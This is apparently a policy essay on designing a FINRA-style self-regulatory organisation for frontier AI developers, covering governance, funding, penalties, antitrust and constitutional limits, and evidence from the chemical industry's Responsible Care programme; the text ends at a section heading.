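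The accused company would already know most of the secrets in its own case, so the body would seldom need to hide evidence from it. Two likely exceptions are the name of an employee who complained and government intelligence about an attack. A company cannot properly answer evidence it cannot see, so the panel should not base a finding on such evidence alone. An individual may have less access to evidence than the company does. If the company has fired the manager in the example, she may need its access logs to defend herself, and the body should make the company produce them.

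### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Thomas would also give independent governors a two- or three-seat majority on an AI body's board. They would have staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a president could not replace them all at once.

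Independent governors know less about AI. Thomas answers that technical staff would write the rules, so governors mainly need judgement and a willingness to challenge people. He compares the ideal governor to an activist investor, while Hassabis would like eminent scientists. Independence can also weaken over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public governors' interests could change and gradually turn the board away from the public's priorities.

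Another drawback of Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is that the industry could block anyone it expected to be strict. A nominating committee would propose candidates, and each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, because Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint its own.

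Thomas prefers having the member companies elect governors to the industry seats over giving each company a seat. If each company had a seat and independents held a two-seat majority, six companies would mean a board of 14 and 12 companies a board of 26, which is too many to decide anything quickly. If the companies elected four governors between them, the board could stay at 10. An elected governor also has to win support from several companies, so she has less reason to push rules that help only her own.

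Elections might leave a small company unrepresented, especially if the largest companies voted together. They also achieve little in a body with three members. Thomas accepts that each founding member may need its own seat at first, but wants the law to require elections once membership passes a set number.

None of this stops industry governors from voting on a rival's case. The simplest solution is to let them help write the rules but leave disciplinary appeals to the independent governors. On a board of 10, that would leave six people to hear an appeal.

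### Separating investigators from judges

People who have spent a year building a case tend to believe in it, so they should not also decide it. FINRA keeps its hearing officers separate from its enforcement staff, though both work for FINRA. An AI industry body might go years between hearings, so full-time judges would be wasteful. It could pay a few outside lawyers to be on call, but they would have little practice at judging AI cases.

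Cato would separate the work further. It objects to one private organisation setting standards, investigating, judging and punishing, because that organisation could decide which companies get to compete. Dividing these jobs makes coordination harder. Cato also warns that if several bodies covered different risks, developers might try to come under the most lenient one.

### Who pays

If the largest of three members supplied half the budget, the panel would be judging a company that could halve the body's staff by leaving. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, an arrangement that damaged trust in the ratings.

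Thomas's levy on companies that sell computing power would avoid this. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The sellers would pass the cost on to their customers, so even foreign developers that used American data centres would contribute. But researchers and small firms would pay too, and the levy would need a further rule for companies such as Google that train models in their own data centres.

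The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only funders outside the industry should pay for defining what "safe" means, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. That would protect the standards better than a levy, as long as governments or charities kept paying. A voluntary body doesn't yet have outside funding or a levy, but it could ask members to pay several years' fees in advance and keep the fees of any member that resigned.

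### Fixed penalties and published decisions

Penalty guidelines limit how much a judge's bias can affect the penalty. FINRA has such guidelines, and its staff check proposed settlements against them. An AI industry body might set a delay of 15 to 25 weeks as the penalty for deliberately skipping a test when that saved six weeks, and require the panel to give reasons for going outside that range.

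Fixed penalties also let a company calculate whether a breach is worth it. That does little harm if the penalty exceeds the gain, but the body would set its first penalties with almost no cases to learn from, so it should revise them every year or two.

Publishing decisions lets outsiders check whether the body treats its largest funder like everyone else. However, a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped could help someone cause another escape. The body could publish the rule, the finding, the penalty and the reasons, and keep the technical details in a confidential annex. An independent governor should approve each omission, because a company would otherwise be tempted to hide embarrassing facts by calling them trade secrets.

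### Why a body run for its members enforces too little

Even fair judges can hear only the cases that reach them, and the industry body decides how hard to look for violations. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a client gives money to an agent, such as a broker, who could lie about how an investment turned out. The industry's body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and it aims to make its members as well off as possible.

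Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested the model in a laboratory, using an investment that returns either 200 or 20. A broker who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180. Suppose the body investigates a share q of the poor results that brokers report, takes back the 180 from anyone it catches, and the broker is indifferent to risk. Lying then earns him (1 − q) × 180 on average, so the client has to offer a success fee at least that large to keep him honest:

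fee = (1 − q) × 180

If the body never investigates, the broker's fee is 180 and the client keeps 20 of the 200. If it investigates 67% of poor results, the fee falls to about 59 and the client keeps about 141. Brokers therefore earn more when their own body investigates less. Competition does not bring the fee down, because clients know that a broker who charged less would have a reason to cheat. The body still investigates a little, because some clients would otherwise take their money elsewhere.

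The threat of government enforcement changes this because the body's members would rather the body investigated than the government did. In the model, the government sees how often the body investigates and then decides whether to investigate too. Its investigations cost more because it knows less about the industry, and clients pay for them, which drives some clients away.

The table shows the main version of the experiment, in which the players could choose no investigations, 32% or 67%. The payoffs are the points participants could earn.

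| Body investigates | Members' payoff with no government | Government's best response | Members' payoff then | Customers' payoff then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | 0% | 11 | 13 |

If the government could not respond, the body would choose an investigation rate of 32%. When the government can respond, a rate of 67% is best for the body's members, and the government then has no need to investigate. Van Koten and Ortmann found that participants behaved broadly as the model predicted. The threat of government investigation is not always enough, though. In another version, the investment succeeded half the time instead of a quarter, and the body could choose no investigations, a rate of 37% or a rate of 89%. Members then did better if the body chose 37% and the government investigated as well.

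In the model, the industry body investigates just enough to keep the government from stepping in. If the government had few investigators, or little interest in using them, the body would do little enforcement too. By this reasoning, more testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make an AI body stricter even if they never opened a case, as long as the Center had the power to punish. SAFA as planned faces no threat of government enforcement, so the model predicts that it would be lenient.

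### Where the model may not fit AI

In the model, the victims are customers, who can refuse to deal with a dishonest industry. Most people harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack or a biological weapon would never have bought anything from the developer. They have no purchases to withhold, so their losses put less pressure on the body. This suggests that an AI body would be even more lenient about such dangers than the model implies, unless its members feared lawsuits or new laws.

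The model also treats the members as having one shared interest. But AI companies differ, and Thomas argues that some developer will always gain when the body enforces a particular rule, because the rule burdens its rivals more. That could make a small body stricter than the model predicts, though probably not for rules that burden all members about equally, which they might all prefer not to enforce.

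DeMarzo and colleagues also assume that an investigation reveals the truth and that the government acts in customers' interests. But honest experts may still disagree about whether a model is dangerous after an AI investigation, and a government might want its country's developers to launch quickly.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty later found, in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), that investigations by an industry body can leave customers worse off by displacing the penalties of a bad reputation. A hospital might stop asking hard questions about a developer's testing once the developer was in good standing with SAFA. If SAFA rarely investigated anyone, the hospital would be worse off.

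### The argument over industry capture

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be part of AI regulation but not all of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Wilkins (2026), his colleague at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, goes further in *Fear Itself*. He argues that companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors, and wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

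FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called the current revision of its rules a path towards "appeasement" of the industry, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). By contrast, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, by Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argues that FINRA is not accountable to the industry as a true SRO would be, yet also lacks the public accountability of a government agency. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing such bodies, on the grounds that they are opaque and exercise powers that belong to government.

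Cato argues that loose government supervision of an AI body would let a private organisation use public power without being accountable for it, while close supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Supporters reply that capture threatens every regulator. Thomas argued in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. But an SRO might only add a second place to lobby, since nothing in the plan would stop companies from lobbying Congress. Thomas makes a stronger argument about staff. Congress could in theory let a government agency pay engineers $1 million a year and raise its budget from industry, but it has not, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs with such freedoms.

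Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, answered the abolitionist case a year later in the same newspaper, the Washington Examiner. In *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he concedes that capture is a particular danger when a body starts with only a few companies. He would therefore bar members from deciding who has to join, and have a federal agency review serious penalties before they take effect. His position is close to Cato's, although he would accept a single body.

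Hoefer would also end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. That would give the body a reason to show results, but it might have decided only two or three contested cases by then. A developer facing a large penalty in the fourth year could also try to prolong its appeal until the body closed.

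## What competition and constitutional law allow

When rival AI companies agree to punish one of their number, they restrict a competitor's business, which US competition (antitrust) law may forbid even if their motive is safety. A body that acts under a statute faces much less antitrust risk, but it exercises some of the government's power, and the US Constitution limits how much of that power Congress can give to private organisations. Close supervision by a public agency helps with both problems.

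### Why a joint penalty can be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning courts will not consider any justification.

Suppose a voluntary body delays the developer's next model by 20 weeks because of the six-week breach. The developer sues, claiming that its rivals agreed to keep its product off the market. If it wins and proves $400 million in lost profit, it can collect triple that amount, $1.2 billion, and could collect all of it from any one of the companies that took part. The developer's signature on the membership contract might weaken its case but would not necessarily defeat it. Customers and state attorneys general could sue too.

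The ban applies to agreements, so a company that acts alone is usually safe. One cloud provider can generally decide for itself to stop hosting a developer, but if three providers agree to do so, they may have organised an illegal boycott.

### Five Supreme Court cases

American dress designs had no copyright protection in the 1930s, and cheaper manufacturers copied them. In response, the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members made dresses and fabrics, refused to supply shops that stocked copies. It sent inspectors into shops, held hearings on whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who broke the boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order to stop these practices. The Court would not consider whether the guild's methods were reasonable, and objected that it had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. An AI body with investigators, hearings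 and fines would look uncomfortably similar, especially if members also refused to deal with an offender's customers. The body's best defense would be that it protects the public, whereas the guild protected its members from cheaper competition.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the Exchange told member firms in 1959 to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. The Exchange gave Silver no warning and refused to explain. The Supreme Court held that this would normally be an illegal boycott. The Exchange's duty under federal securities law to police its members might have excused a properly justified cut-off, but not one made without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. No agency could review the Exchange's decision at the time, and the Court indicated that its ruling might have been different if one could. An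 AI industry body with a statutory duty to police its members, supervised by an agency, could therefore use a defence that is unavailable to a voluntary body without that duty.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most worrying case for AI companies. The society's ethics code barred engineers from bidding against one another on price. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recounts the society's defence that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and judges could not exempt an industry because competition there seemed dangerous. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they said they must stop racing because racing is unsafe. A testing standard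 is easier to defend, since it gives customers information and leaves developers free to compete on price and quality.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held the society liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor gained from. The society wrote a widely used safety code for boilers, and Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the dominant maker of such devices was vice-chairman of the society's committee on that part of the code. He and the chairman worked out a question to send to the society, and the chairman drafted a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The dominant maker's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. An AI body could likewise have to pay for what a member's engineer does in its name, so its own staff should write any official interpretation of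 a standard.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) was more favorable to private bodies. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without notice, an explanation or a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, or illegal "per se", unless the expelled shop could show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal either, because the hearing requirement in *Silver* had come from the securities statute.

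Expulsion from today's Frontier Model Forum would probably pass this test, since xAI has competed without belonging to it. The legal risk would rise if large customers bought only from members. Expulsion from a voluntary body deters companies only if the value of membership, V in the earlier formula, is high, but a high V also makes expulsion harder to defend in court.

### Safer and riskier penalties

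The ratings below are inferences from these cases. No court has ruled on a penalty by an AI safety body.

| Penalty | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published finding | Low if accurate | Each customer decides separately what to do about it |
| Withdrawal of a certificate after a fair hearing | Fairly low | The developer can still sell its model |
| Fine under the membership contract | Moderate | It raises a competitor's costs, so the rule behind it has to be defensible |
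| Expulsion | Depends on the value of membership | *Northwest* protects it only if companies can compete without belonging |
| Joint refusal to deal | High | It resembles the Fashion Guild's boycott |
| Agreed halt in releases | High | Competitors are restricting supply |
| Agreement not to hire someone | High | Employers are restricting competition for staff |

Withdrawing a certificate carries much more legal risk if members agree among themselves to act on it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that the American Gas Association had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Google and Microsoft would risk a similar claim if they sat on an AI body and agreed not to host models it had not certified. The body should publish its finding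 and leave each cloud provider to set its own policy.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead thinks a court might treat an agreement to slow or pause development as a restriction on output and hold it illegal per se. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability test stops work on that model, and other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

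Felstead finds little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but such a pause may not last. A formal agreement between developers carries the most legal risk. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. The features that make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for defectors, also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

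Delaying a single offender may be easier to defend than an industry-wide pause, since customers can still buy from everyone else. But the rivals who impose the delay gain sales, which makes their motives look worse. Having independent people decide the case would help, though a court might still ask who had agreed to be bound by the decision.

An industry-wide bar on an engineer could also expose the companies to criminal prosecution. The Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would treat agreements not to hire one another's workers as crimes when they are not part of a legitimate collaboration, although it has struggled to convince juries. A short bar from one role, after a proven breach, might count as a reasonable part of a genuine safety programme. Publishing the finding and letting each company decide for itself whether to hire her would carry less legal risk.

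### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. The ban expressly covers limits on production and technical development, so an agreement to halt AI releases would clearly risk breaching it. An agreement can be exempt if it brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

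European judges seem more willing than American ones to accept a public-interest reason for a penalty imposed by a private body. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two swimmers challenged their doping bans. The EU's Court of Justice held that competition law applied to the anti-doping rules but let them stand, because they served the aim of fair sport and the swimmers had not shown that the penalties were excessive. In 2023, ruling on football's proposed Super League, the Court said this defence is unavailable where the object of a rule is to restrict competition. It also expected a body with power to exclude competitors to have clear, objective and proportionate criteria. A moderate penalty for skipping a test would have a reasonable chance of being upheld under these rulings if the AI body had published its rules beforehand.

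### What officials and companies said in 2026

American companies have had no general federal guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

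Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called new guidance "key to promoting certainty" and said the law encourages collaborations that help competition, as Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reported. He was more guarded about AI. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted him in April as wanting America to be a "giant" in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". He offered AI companies no exemption in either statement.

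Anthropic has said that clarity on antitrust would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of a lawsuit may already limit cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only already public models, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention, though a wish to protect commercial secrets would explain the choice equally well.

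The White House's instruction to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards gives them limited protection from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no immunity.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies taking part. A body run by three developers might not qualify as balanced. Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. He proposes that Congress add a narrow, time-limited exception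 for restrictions tied to a demonstrated safety risk. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information on AI dangers, modelled on one that Congress passed in 2015 for cyber threats.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, warned that the review often takes months. An industry body could reasonably wait that long for an opinion on its penalty rules, but not each time it needed to act on a dangerous model.

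A statute that required developers to stop at a defined danger level would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Thomas wants the statute creating his proposed body to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination, and the Defense Production Act could provide protection until then. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or keep out newcomers.

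### When a private body uses government power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation can exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a public agency. The doctrine would not stop the planned SAFA from fining members who had agreed to fines in a contract, but it would apply once Congress forced companies to obey SAFA.

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecom companies to subsidise service for people who lack it, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the charge. The Court upheld this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect. An AI body would be in a similar position if it tested models and sent recommendations to an agency, but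 not if it ordered models off the market itself.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned something much closer to the second kind. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, of disobeying an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast-track process. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a preliminary ruling that this probably violated the doctrine, because Alpine could be out of business before any public official had considered its case.

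The ruling was narrow. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) quotes the court as saying it did not question any sanction enforced "after the SEC has affirmed it". It is unclear how far the reasoning extends to AI. Google would easily survive a 20-week delay, but the same delay could ruin a start-up with a single model, which would make the start-up's case resemble Alpine's.

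### The horse-racing authority

In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, struck down the Authority's rule-making power in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule on policy grounds. Congress then let the FTC change the Authority's rules, and all three appeals courts that considered the amended rule-making power upheld it.

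The courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority are unconstitutional. The Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC, which can only review a penalty afterwards. By June the Authority had listed more than 3,300 rulings. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the decision.

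The judges compared the arrangement to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police can cancel a ticket later, the enthusiasts are still enforcing the law. Many drivers would also pay a reduced fine to end the matter, so no official would review their cases. AI developers might settle for the same reason. To meet this objection, an AI statute could require the supervisor to approve investigations, charges and settlements, though this would slow minor cases.

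The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's finding that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision". He reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the Authority's rules to control enforcement too. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to rewrite the division of powers that Congress chose.

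The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that Oklahoma and other states asked the Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and that the Authority filed its response on 28 August. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explained in July that the Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold, so the Authority could keep working in most of that court's territory.

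### Could Congress create a FINRA for AI?

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that the Constitution doesn't allow such a regulator, because he believes FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, with Senate confirmation for the most senior. Nobody appoints FINRA's leaders in this way, yet they write rules and punish people who break them. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government and made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

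Courts have not so far accepted the argument that directors of a private regulatory body must be appointed under the Appointments Clause. Even the Fifth Circuit, which was hostile to the horse-racing body's enforcement powers, held that the clause did not apply to the body's directors because the body was a private organisation. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objected that this would let the government escape constitutional limits by creating a corporation. The objection is serious, and the Supreme Court could eventually agree with it. In *Alpine*, the D.C. Circuit left the question open, refusing an injunction sought on this ground because the firm had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

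Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, thinks Congress could use private bodies if a public agency controlled the sanctions, as in his Cato Institute plan. The more power a body has over companies that never agreed to its rules, the more public control he thinks it needs, including politically accountable appointments for its key officials. Those appointments would partly answer Morgan. Frazier would also have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation decide which models are capable enough to be covered and set a minimum level of testing.

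Joseph Hoefer argues in the Washington Examiner that an industry body's constitutional position changes when membership becomes compulsory. Congress did not generally require brokerage firms to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. An AI body could therefore start with voluntary members and learn which tests work before Congress decides how much power to give it.

Thomas would make membership compulsory and give the supervisor most of the SEC's powers over FINRA that the Fifth Circuit noted, including direct enforcement. He worries that a political supervisor could abuse the power to edit rules, so he would limit edits to subjects listed in the statute. He would also require public comment on requests for new rules and written reasons for any edit, and let courts settle disputes.

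Thomas's plan is weaker on control of the board, because the supervisor could not remove governors. The Fifth Circuit counted the same feature against the horse-racing authority and noted that the SEC can remove FINRA's governors for cause. Thomas could give the supervisor the same power and define cause as misconduct or neglect of duty, so that it could not remove a governor for voting to delay a politically favoured company's model.

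## How bodies with and without penalties have performed

Joint penalties carry legal risks, so an AI industry body might prefer to set standards and rely on good faith and peer pressure. The American chemical industry ran roughly this kind of programme from 1989. Its factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare companies inside and outside the programme.

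### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that polls showed most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

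The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify what results a company had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how much and where. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled any.

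The association increased the pressure over time. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, in 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and began reporting slow companies to a committee of its board. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned instead. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send the ranking to all of them.

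### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox used emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

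Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox adjusted for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The results are therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

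The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that trend alone doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their performance look worse than it was.

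Members and non-members are hard to compare fairly when companies choose whether to join. If companies join because their pollution is unusually hard to reduce, they will look bad even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it would not directly change the emissions of a Dow plant in Louisiana.

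"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership of Responsible Care, the industry's own programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to almost four years of that decline.

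The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample, measured pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in several of its tests. The method also assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for the company to clean up its others, which may not be quite true. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

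King and Lenox compare membership to insurance to explain why it might make a company dirtier. A member that has an accident or faces a lawsuit can say that it followed the industry's accepted practices, so it has less to fear from carelessness. Inspectors may also have watched members less closely. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

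### Why accidents may have fallen anyway

The programme looks much better when judged by industrial accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), studied 2,963 plants over the same years in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%.

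Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 a year against 1.12. The large benefit comes from a statistical model of what would have happened to members if they hadn't joined. For the model, the economists needed a reason for joining that doesn't affect accidents, and they used air-pollution law. A company that already has to cut certain air pollutants by law loses little by promising Responsible Care the same cuts, so the good publicity may be reason enough to join. The filters and incinerators it installs have little effect on whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

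This reasoning is sensible, but the size of the result is hard to believe. The model in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. It also implies that the programme prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants of the kinds its codes cover most directly. Those accidents are a subset of all accidents, so the programme cannot have reduced them by more than it reduced the total unless other accidents increased. The main results are also statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the model shows no clear effect on fatal accidents.

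A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar non-member plants, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This figure seems safer to use. The benefit would still be worth about $180 million a year by the economists' estimate.

The pollution and accident findings can both be true because the two problems cost companies different amounts to fix. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company can prevent many accidents by making its managers more attentive. Workers cooperate because they don't want to get hurt, and the company saves on insurance and legal claims. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and since the law did not restrict several of the reported chemicals, a company might get nothing back for the expense. Responsible Care gave chief executives a reason to be attentive, since they had to sign a yearly report and face their peers at regional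 meetings, but it gave them no reason to spend money they would never recover.

The programme also helped the industry's reputation somewhat. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. This protected the companies, but not necessarily the people living near their plants.

Guarding a model against theft might be the AI equivalent of preventing accidents, since the developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals it. Peer pressure could plausibly improve this protection. Holding back a finished model for another month of testing is more like buying pollution equipment, because the developer bears the cost and other people get most of the benefit. A body without penalties will probably do worst on the rules that cost its members the most.

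### What outside certification changed

Critics had complained that companies assessed themselves, and in 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have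 missed a modest improvement.

One likely reason is that certifiers checked for procedures rather than results. An optional check that the association introduced in 1994 tested whether a company had a system in place, such as a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the system worked. If the compulsory version was similar, a company could pass without reducing its emissions. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, measured the pollution itself. An AI body that certified that a developer had safety procedures would be repeating the chemical industry's approach.

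### Which companies join a body that can expel them

A body's penalties may also affect who joins. If a programme never expels anyone, a careless company can join for the reputation without changing its practices. Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for this pattern among more than 4,000 companies by comparing four trade-association programmes in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) compares four self-regulation programmes. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of them, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox presents the link to expulsion as speculation. This caution is reasonable because four programmes are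 too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences between making paper and making chemicals.

For AI, this matters more in a body with open membership than in one like SAFA, whose likely founders are already known. If membership later became a selling point, smaller developers with poor records would want to join too. A credible threat of expulsion might deter them, but then the body's auditors wouldn't examine them.

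### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

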